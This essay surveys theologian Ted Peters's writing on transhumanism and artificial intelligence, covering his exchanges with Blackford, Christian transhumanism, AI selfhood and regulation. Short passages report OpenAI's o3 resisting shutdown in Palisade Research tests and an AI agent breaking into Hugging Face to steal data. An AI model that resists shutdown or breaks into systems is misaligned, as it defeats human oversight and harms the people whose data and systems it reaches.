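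A better objection is that a copy of a person might not be that person. Some defenders of transhumanism accept this. Metanexus' *H+: Transhumanism*, a reply to another of the 2008 papers, points out that copying something leaves two of it, so uploading would emulate a brain without transferring anyone's consciousness. The original person would presumably still die.

Resurrection raises a similar problem, because something has to make the person God raises the same one who died. Peters can give his 2005 answer that the person's relation to God continues, and nobody can duplicate that relation by scanning a brain. An atheist would not accept this answer, but it gives Peters a principled reason for treating the hope of resurrection differently from the hope of uploading. In 2024 he adds that uploading would be undesirable even if it worked, because it would preserve people forever in their present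 estrangement from God.

### Russell Blackford's reply

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and outspoken atheist, edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where transhumanists often published. He first responded to Peters's essay in a blog post, *Transhumanist Theology* (2008), calling it the best in the issue. He replied at greater length in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*.

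For Blackford, transhumanism comes down to the idea that using technology to enhance human capacities is desirable, within limits still to be worked out. Peters never argues against this idea. He argues against a synthesis of Young and Kurzweil, whose views many transhumanists reject, and presents this as a criticism of the whole movement.

I think Blackford is right about this, and the proof is that Peters accepts the basic idea himself.

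Still, the belief in progress that Peters criticized is common among transhumanists. James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, describes the movement as torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness that new technologies may bring as many risks as benefits. Philippe Verdoux, in IEET's *Rational Capitulationism*, calls progress a kind of default assumption in transhumanist thought. But Verdoux rejects that assumption and still supports transhumanism, so Peters seems to have been wrong to treat the belief as necessary to it.

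Blackford also attacks the step from *futurum* to progress. A person can believe that the future grows out of present causes and still fear that it will be dreadful. Peters's own past provides an example, since the Club of Rome expected present trends to lead to collapse, without invoking divine intervention or believing in progress.

Blackford is again more persuasive on religious opposition. Peters quotes scripture to show that Christianity welcomes the new, but transhumanists want to know what churches with political influence will do. Blackford mentions past religious resistance to anaesthesia and the Catholic Church's continuing rejection of contraception. Peters already knew of such opposition, having just spent years arguing with Christian opponents of stem cell research.

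Blackford's reply on sin is weaker. He answers Peters's example of computer viruses by saying that most people don't write them and regard those who do as pests. He adds that human beings are also sympathetic and cooperative, and that ordinary self-interest isn't wicked. He is right, but a few malicious people can do enormous harm with powerful enough technology. Peters's account of sin also covers much more than malice, including respectable people who harm others while feeling justified, so the virus was a poor illustration of it.

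The "trite truths" of Blackford's title are six points that he thinks everyone already accepts. The fifth is that people will typically use new technologies out of self-interest and sometimes out of spite. Bostrom had published a long article on the risks of human extinction in 2002, so transhumanists had already thought about misuse. Blackford concludes that Peters's caution could come from inside the movement, and invites him to be its friendly critic. Blackford is right as far as policy goes. He can't adopt Peters's belief that only God can bring about the final transformation, but that belief makes little difference to which research either man would allow.

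Peters doesn't appear to have answered Blackford directly. His abstract for a 2009 conference, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist Vision*, doesn't mention Blackford. In it he says, more mildly, that transhumanist assumptions "tend to be naive" and that a theologian will celebrate the attempt to improve people physically and mentally. In 2024 he was still quoting Young on the will to evolve as the transhumanist view of human nature, so he evidently never accepted the complaint about sources.

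### A transhumanist sympathiser

Peters later became friendlier to transhumanism. In "Progress and Provolution", a 2011 chapter in Ronald Cole-Turner's *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, he declared some sympathy for the movement. But he still answered no to the question in the chapter's subtitle, whether transhumanism will leave sin behind.

In the 2014 talk, Peters told transhumanists in person that their movement resembles a religion in some ways, because it looks for transcendence in the future and asks the present generation to sacrifice for its more intelligent descendants. But he wouldn't class it as a new religious movement, because it has no guru and no real worship. He bet that it would fail to deliver utopia, but hoped that transhumanists would "give it their best shot", since the by-products might include useful therapies.

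"Theologians Testing Transhumanism" followed in *Theology and Science* in 2015, and its title became the name of a project with Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green. The same issue carried an article by Michael LaTorra on Buddhist transhumanism, so Peters was now giving space in his journal to people who wanted to combine the movement with a religion.

In a 2020 statement for a website called I Am Transhuman, Peters described himself as "a transhumanist sympathizer who incorporates H+ with a critical eye". He applauded transhumanists for imagining a better future and working towards it, but warned that sin might turn technology to destruction before that future arrived. Blackford had offered him a similar role in 2008. Peters's warning had changed little since then, but he now put his agreement first.

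The project with Gouw and Green led to *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022), a collection with 25 contributors. The advocates of transhumanism come from several traditions and want different things from technology. Lincoln Cannon argues that Mormonism is already implicitly transhumanist, because Mormons believe in an embodied God and expect people to become like him partly through practical work. LaTorra thinks material abundance and longer, healthier lives would give people the contentment on which higher Buddhist practice builds. Hughes finds common ground between transhumanists and Unitarian Universalists, who also distrust dogma and church authority.

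The Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson objects that transhumanists are working towards the extinction of the human race, and that their plans for disembodied immortality devalue the bodily life God has given. Green, one of the editors, titled his chapter "Technological Progress? Yes. Transhumanism? No." But he would still work with transhumanists where longer lives and greater abilities help people to pursue truth, the common good and union with God.

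Peters's work on transhumanism has since helped other Christians writing about it. Adams (2025), a long discussion paper for the Australian organisation ISCAST, acknowledges his advice.

### Which word is the noun?

The Christian Transhumanist Association, led by Micah Redding, wants Christians to take part in debates about artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and space exploration. Redding sees technology as an expression of the image of God in human beings, and thinks it may have a place in God's plans for redemption. Peters calls this agenda a healthy path forward, but in his 2024 article he asks Redding's followers to consider a different name.

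Peters says that the noun matters most in the phrase "Christian Transhumanism". The phrase suggests that transhumanists have become religious while keeping their own programme. He doubts this is possible, because some defining parts of the programme may contradict what Christians believe about human nature and salvation. "Transhumanist Christianity" suggests a change in how Christians understand their mission. They would examine transhumanist proposals and adopt only those that served that mission.

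Suppose a church must decide whether to support research into slowing ageing. Under the first name, as Peters understands it, longer life is already the goal and Christians help promote it. Under the second, the church first asks what the extra years are for and who would get them. It might then support the research, or decide that basic medicine for the poor comes first.

Peters sets three conditions for any such Christianity. Christians should thank God for human creativity, treat technology as a means to ends that technology itself can't determine, and rely on grace for salvation because sin will persist. The first two repeat his 2005 position. He also largely endorses the "moderate" transhumanism of the German philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke, who accepts enhancement but rejects replacing human beings with posthumans. However, Peters thinks Göcke pays too little attention to sin.

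Redding's side has a fair answer to the point about names. He describes Christian transhumanism as a conversation in which Christians bring their values into the movement and also rethink their own religion, which already includes most of what Peters wants from the other phrase. Cannon has even less reason to choose between the two phrases, since he believes that his religion contained the transhumanist hope from the start. Blackford's objection again applies to Peters's claim that "defining elements" of transhumanism may be incompatible with Christianity, because Peters accepts the one idea that Blackford considers essential.

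Others think no wording will help. Wesley J. Smith, a writer on bioethics, argued in *First Things* in 2022 that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. He says transhumanists are materialists who hope to achieve immortality for themselves, while Christians receive eternal life as God's mercy. Smith's article is the sort of religious resistance that Blackford had told Peters to expect.

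Cole-Turner gives the most interesting theological defence. He agrees that Christian hope goes beyond anything creation can produce by itself. But he holds that God's transforming presence always works through created things, including technology, so theologians shouldn't contrast God's gift too sharply with what people make. This poses some difficulty for Peters's distinction between *futurum* and *adventus*. Peters can accept much of this argument, since he believes that *adventus* makes human creativity possible, but it is harder for him to accept that God might use a technology to make people less sinful.

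A questioner at the 2014 talk suggested that if malicious desires are rooted in brain chemistry, engineers might eventually correct them. Peters compared this to Socrates, who expected death to free him from the desires of the body, but he didn't address the biology. In 2024 he argued that greater intelligence doesn't cure sin and that a better world depends on people choosing well. That is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to make people kind, but it doesn't address a treatment that acts directly on impulses. Peters knows that transhumanists hope for such a treatment, because in *Religious Transhumanism Resources* (2022) he lists "poor impulse control" among the natural limits they refuse to accept.

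## Artificial intelligence: from the 2018 essay collection to 2026

Peters came to machine minds partly through his work on aliens. Some scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence expect to find machines, because a civilisation much older than ours might have replaced its biological members with something more durable. Peters (2016), in *Outer space and cyber space*, asked what justifies such a search and found four assumptions behind it, all borrowed from transhumanism:

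- Life on Earth will evolve towards intelligence that is no longer biological.
- Aliens who have evolved for longer will have better science and technology.
- Superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human being's), uploaded brains and disembodied minds belong together.
- A drive towards greater intelligence guides evolution.

Peters thought all four were weak, especially the last, which evolutionary biologists don't support. His criticism is a good reply to anyone who thinks nature was bound to produce superintelligent machines somewhere. It matters much less for forecasts about AI on Earth, because engineers here are trying to build such machines on purpose.

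### AI and IA

In 2018 Peters edited *AI and IA: Utopia or Extinction?*, an essay collection from ATF Press in Adelaide. In it, Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, wrote about the "enchantment" of AI, and Alan Weissenbacher wrote about faulty assumptions and original sin. In *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (Patheos, 2023), Peters recalled that he had pictured a fork in the road between utopia and extinction.

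AI in the title means building intelligence into machines. IA stands for intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence by technical means such as brain implants. (One page on Peters's website expands it as "intelligent automation", which is a mistake.)

Peters explained the difference to AI and Faith using the example of Elon Musk, who has warned that an intelligent machine might take over the world but whose company Neuralink develops brain implants. He sees no contradiction in this. He thinks everyone should support the implants as medicine, based on the same principle of beneficence he had applied to stem cells.

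Peters has doubts about enhancing human intelligence. If a surgeon gave a healthy woman an implant containing Wikipedia, updated daily by satellite, she could tell you the population of any city without checking her phone. Peters has no moral objection to this, but he doesn't think it would make her more intelligent. Transhumanists who think the mind consists of information may assume that adding data expands it. Peters thinks human intelligence belongs to a self, and that access to more information doesn't change the self.

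Peters's point about selfhood is convincing against a crude version of IA, such as an implant that stores Wikipedia. Someone could have every article on chess in her head and still play badly. But the point leaves more ambitious versions open. A different implant might let her hold more things in mind at once, so that she could follow arguments that were once too hard for her. Most people would call that an increase in intelligence, and it wouldn't require a new self.

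### More intelligence, more love?

Peters doesn't think IA would give people what they most need, even if it worked. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, Peters (2019) compares transhumanism with Gnosticism, an ancient form of religion that promised salvation through knowledge. The Gnostics blamed the human condition on ignorance and waited for a redeemer to enlighten them. In Peters's reading, transhumanists put intelligence in the place of the divine spark and the Singularity in the place of the redeemer.

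Peters repeats the early Christians' answer to the Gnostics that people can know everything they need to know and still choose evil, because the fault is in the will. A superintelligence would therefore not rescue anyone from sin, and might only provide more opportunities for exploitation and violence. He ranks love above intelligence as the highest value, and says only God's grace can change the will.

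In a second article that year, *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (Peters, 2019), Peters says that if machines may come to match human reason, theologians must either stop treating reason as what defines humanity or show that people shouldn't put their faith in a posthuman future. He does both, arguing that agape, or self-giving love, shows people how to be truly human and that a superintelligent saviour would be a false messiah. But he adds that people should be grateful if AI research improves human wellbeing along the way.

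Some of the people Peters criticises already agree that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Peters cites, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This is one of Bostrom's main reasons for thinking that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous.

Peters overstates the case for love, however, when he writes that more love increases compassion, peace and harmony at any level of intelligence. Loving parents who believe vaccines are poison will leave their children unprotected. Love gives people the right aim, but they often need knowledge to achieve it, which is presumably why Peters wanted Christians to support medical research.

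In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters (2022) quotes Bostrom's description of posthumans who are "autopotent", meaning they understand their own workings completely and can put themselves into any inner state they like. Peters again concludes that love rather than intelligence is the highest good, and he connects love with compassion and with emptying oneself for the sake of others.

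One objection to Peters is that an autopotent being could simply choose to become more loving. His best answer, in his 2023 post, is that growing in holiness requires the consent of a free will filled with God's Spirit, which neither AI nor IA can supply. But the autopotent being does consent, so Peters has to say that the right kind of love comes only from God, and Bostrom has no reason to accept that.

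### Is anybody home?

In 2019, Peters wrote, "Is AI really intelligent? Not yet." He argued that no computer could use context to interpret words with several meanings or leap to an insight. He also said that there was "nobody home" in a computer, which had no sense of self, no agency, and no goals or values of its own.

The claims about ability are out of date. Chatbots now routinely handle ambiguous words, and an AI has produced a mathematical result that nobody would hesitate to credit to insight if a human had found it. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no, and an internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, as *Matemáticas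 y sus fronteras* reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

Whether AI has agency is less clear. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, Peters himself describes an OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 to steal data. Software that can do this on its own has agency at least in the thin sense of choosing steps towards a goal, though it may have no values and no stake in whether it succeeds.

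The results of 2026 are about function and don't bear on selfhood or love. A proof can be original even if the system that found it has no self to enjoy the discovery, and proving a theorem doesn't show that the system cares about anybody. Philip Hefner told Peters in a 2023 interview that he thinks robots may function as humans without being human, just as a dog that has learned to fetch a beer from the fridge is still a dog.

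Peters's standard for intelligence is also inconsistent. In *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence*, Peters (2024) treats the pursuit of goals as a key mark of intelligence and finds it in the simplest organisms, which look for food and avoid harm. By this standard a bacterium has some intelligence. In 2019, though, he required a machine to match a human being before it counted as intelligent. Peters can reply that the bacterium's goals come from within, since his 2022 list of the marks of intelligence begins with an interior and with behaviour that starts there. But then intelligence depends on selfhood, and no feat of reasoning could show that a machine is intelligent. It would be clearer to say that machines are now intelligent and probably have no selves.

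By 2024 Peters was treating it as an open question whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would need a self. He drew on Paul Tillich's idea that a self is a centre that can look at the world as something separate while knowing that it belongs to that world. He also used the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber's idea that one becomes an "I" only by relating to a "Thou". Peters mentioned the Buddhist teaching that the self is an illusion as well, in which case a machine might only acquire the same illusion that humans have.

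In November 2025 Peters went further in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*. Palisade Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had reported that OpenAI's model o3 resisted being shut down, and Peters called this "the first sign of an emergent AI self or ego". The evidence is too weak to support that claim. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it may learn to get around anything that stops it, including an order to shut down, even if it has no self.

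Peters also had his own reason to be careful. That June he had written on Patheos (2025) that AI can't become sinful, although it can make human sin worse, especially sloth. Peters argued that sin begins with anxiety about loss, so a machine that really feared for its existence would already have taken the first step toward sin.

He has since moderated his position. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026), Peters recounts how his son asked Claude to fit the name "Toaster" on a Florida number plate and found it very courteous but not as smart as its reputation. This is a poor test of what these models can do. Peters then asks whether Claude is developing a posthuman self with superintelligence, and again answers, "Not yet." His "not yet" now applies to a superintelligent self, whereas in 2019 it applied to intelligence of any kind.

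### Extinction warnings and regulation

Peters's first suggestion for governing AI came from his years in genetics. In *What can AI Ethics learn from Bioethics and Genetics?*, published by AI and Faith in 2021, he asked whether AI engineers might "steal" from bioethics. He pointed to the four principles of bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: autonomy, justice, nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and beneficence.

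The principles work well for software that reads hospital scans, for example. Beneficence is a reason to use it if it finds cancers earlier, and nonmaleficence means checking how many it misses. Justice requires it to work for every group of patients, and respect for autonomy means doctors should tell patients about it. But medicine also has licensing bodies, and committees that can refuse permission for an experiment. An AI company can release a product to millions of people in a day, often without asking anyone's permission, so the principles would need institutions to enforce them.

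In 2023 about 350 technologists and other public figures signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Peters takes the warning seriously, but in his 2024 article he doubts anyone knows how to reach superintelligence. He cites Erik Larson, a computer scientist who says AI researchers have no theory of how data processing could turn into general intelligence. He also quotes the AGI researcher Mounir Shita, who compares the expected leap to "sprinkling a little magic" on complex algorithms.

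These doubts look weaker now than they did in 2024. Engineers have made great progress without a theory of intelligence, by training large models and finding out afterwards what they can do. The lack of a theory is therefore poor evidence that progress will stop. If anything, it supports the people who signed the warning, because it's hard to control a machine that nobody understands.

Peters also considers what would happen if there were several superintelligences, imagining a chess game in which rival queens fight for control and human beings are the pawns. He worries that even without superintelligence, AI will concentrate power in a few companies and discriminate against people who are already disadvantaged. These are good reasons for regulation whatever one thinks of the Singularity. *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (Molhoek and Peters, 2024), a research brief for CTNS,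 compares AI to the Little Engine that Could, which has reached the top of the hill and is about to roll down the other side at unstoppable speed.

In May 2025 Peters co-signed an open letter in which evangelical and other Christian leaders asked President Trump to preserve American leadership in AI. They said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly. They wanted powerful tools to cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That November Peters welcomed the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

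Peters can support both because he separates tools from superintelligence. He writes in *Technological Salvation?* that AI, IA and even H+ can be tools for Christian ministry. In practice, the two are hard to separate because companies build their tools on general models and then make those same models more capable. A company that follows the letter's call to accelerate may therefore also be approaching the superintelligence that the letter warns about.

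The ban he supports is stricter than the yellow light he gave gene editing. The difference is reasonable because scientists can stop using an editing technique they find dangerous, while a superintelligence might not let anyone stop it. In 2022 Peters had advised Christians to board the transhumanist train and get off when it approached danger, but that advice only works if they can still get off.

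He has become more cautious about IA too. He had told AI and Faith that he saw no moral problem in giving a brain access to Wikipedia, but in 2025 he welcomed the work of United Nations ethicists who think that brain implants combined with AI could threaten mental privacy and freedom of thought. Their concern counts against his earlier example, because an implant that sends Wikipedia into a brain might also send information out.

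### The enlarged collection

Peters returned to the 2018 collection after chatbots had made AI a public issue, and published a much larger edition as *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA* (ATF Press, 2024). One of the questions in the publisher's description is whether this generation has a duty to bring about a future that human beings can't take part in. The last of the book's three sections is about whether there is really an "I" in AI or IA, which is Peters's own question about selfhood.

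The contributors have other concerns. Herzfeld warns that people who treat AI as a person lose sight of its real risks and of the face-to-face relationships it disrupts. Brian Patrick Green argues that God is a kind of craftsman who put possibilities into the universe for people to find and use for good, always with some risk of evil. Ali-Reza Bhojani introduces Islamic ethics, which emphasizes right action. Sunday Akande and Oluwatobi Ife-Adediran would call AI virtuous if it contributed to African liberation, which would require its developers to work with African communities and free it from racial bias. Their test is more specific than anything Peters proposes because it names the people who should benefit.

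Brady Beard, a theological librarian at Emory University, reviewed *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA* for AI and Faith. He calls its 27 chapters a "course in a book" and particularly values the voices from outside Western Christianity. He also finds some chapters strong and others routine, and can't see why Peters put certain essays in the sections he did. The book lacks an index and a full bibliography, which a work of its size needed. Beard recommends it mainly to scholars who are new to the subject. Peters is a founding expert of AI and Faith, and in 2023 he praised its website as perhaps the most accessible place online for the debate, but Beard doesn't seem to have softened his criticism because of this connection.

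Lechang Luke Cheng's five-page review, *Ted Peters, eds. The Promise and Peril of AI and IA*, followed in August 2026. Cheng (2026) dates the book to 2023 and gives its length as 501 pages, while ATF Press lists 548 pages and a release date of 31 October 2024. The earlier date may come from the journal *Agathon*, since the book is also the journal's tenth volume.

### The debate of 2026

In 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the church that defends human dignity against the misuse of AI. Peters used it to open a series of debates on Substack. He asked his guests whether society should support AI that enhances humanity and even produces a posthuman species.

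Hava Tirosh-Samuelson said no and called for careful regulation. Arvin Gouw, Peters's co-editor on religious transhumanism, replied that she was conflating different things, since using AI to diagnose cancer doesn't make anyone posthuman. Carolina Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist, cautiously said yes. She thinks that putting human beings at the centre of everything helped cause the environmental crisis. She would give AI a limited dignity, different from human dignity, so that programmers and users would think about how they treat it.

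Peters answered her himself, starting from Bostrom's distinction between two meanings of dignity. One is an excellence that some people have more of than others and that technology might increase, and the other is the worth that every person has from birth. Peters thinks human rights rest on the second meaning. If dignity depended on excellence, a posthuman with better qualities could claim more of it than humans. He concedes that the metaphysics behind inborn worth may be losing acceptance, but says he won't gamble with human dignity in the meantime.

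This is a sensible precaution, but Peters could have made a stronger argument. In the stem cell debate, he had said that human dignity comes from the future God intends for people. That view doesn't depend on the fixed human nature that Sanz de la Fuente rejects, and it implies that nobody could lose their dignity because a machine had surpassed them.

It might also leave room for machines. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin*, another of Peters's guests points out that theologians have made room for intelligent aliens in their thinking without valuing human beings any less, and suggests that they could do the same for posthuman intelligence. Peters had accepted part of this in 2024, when he wrote that a machine with a self would deserve to be treated as more than a tool. Yet in introducing the debate with Tirosh-Samuelson, he asks whether we might have to "surrender" our dignity to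 superior intelligences. That would follow only if there were a fixed amount of dignity to share, and Peters has long criticised other theologians for thinking about power in that way.
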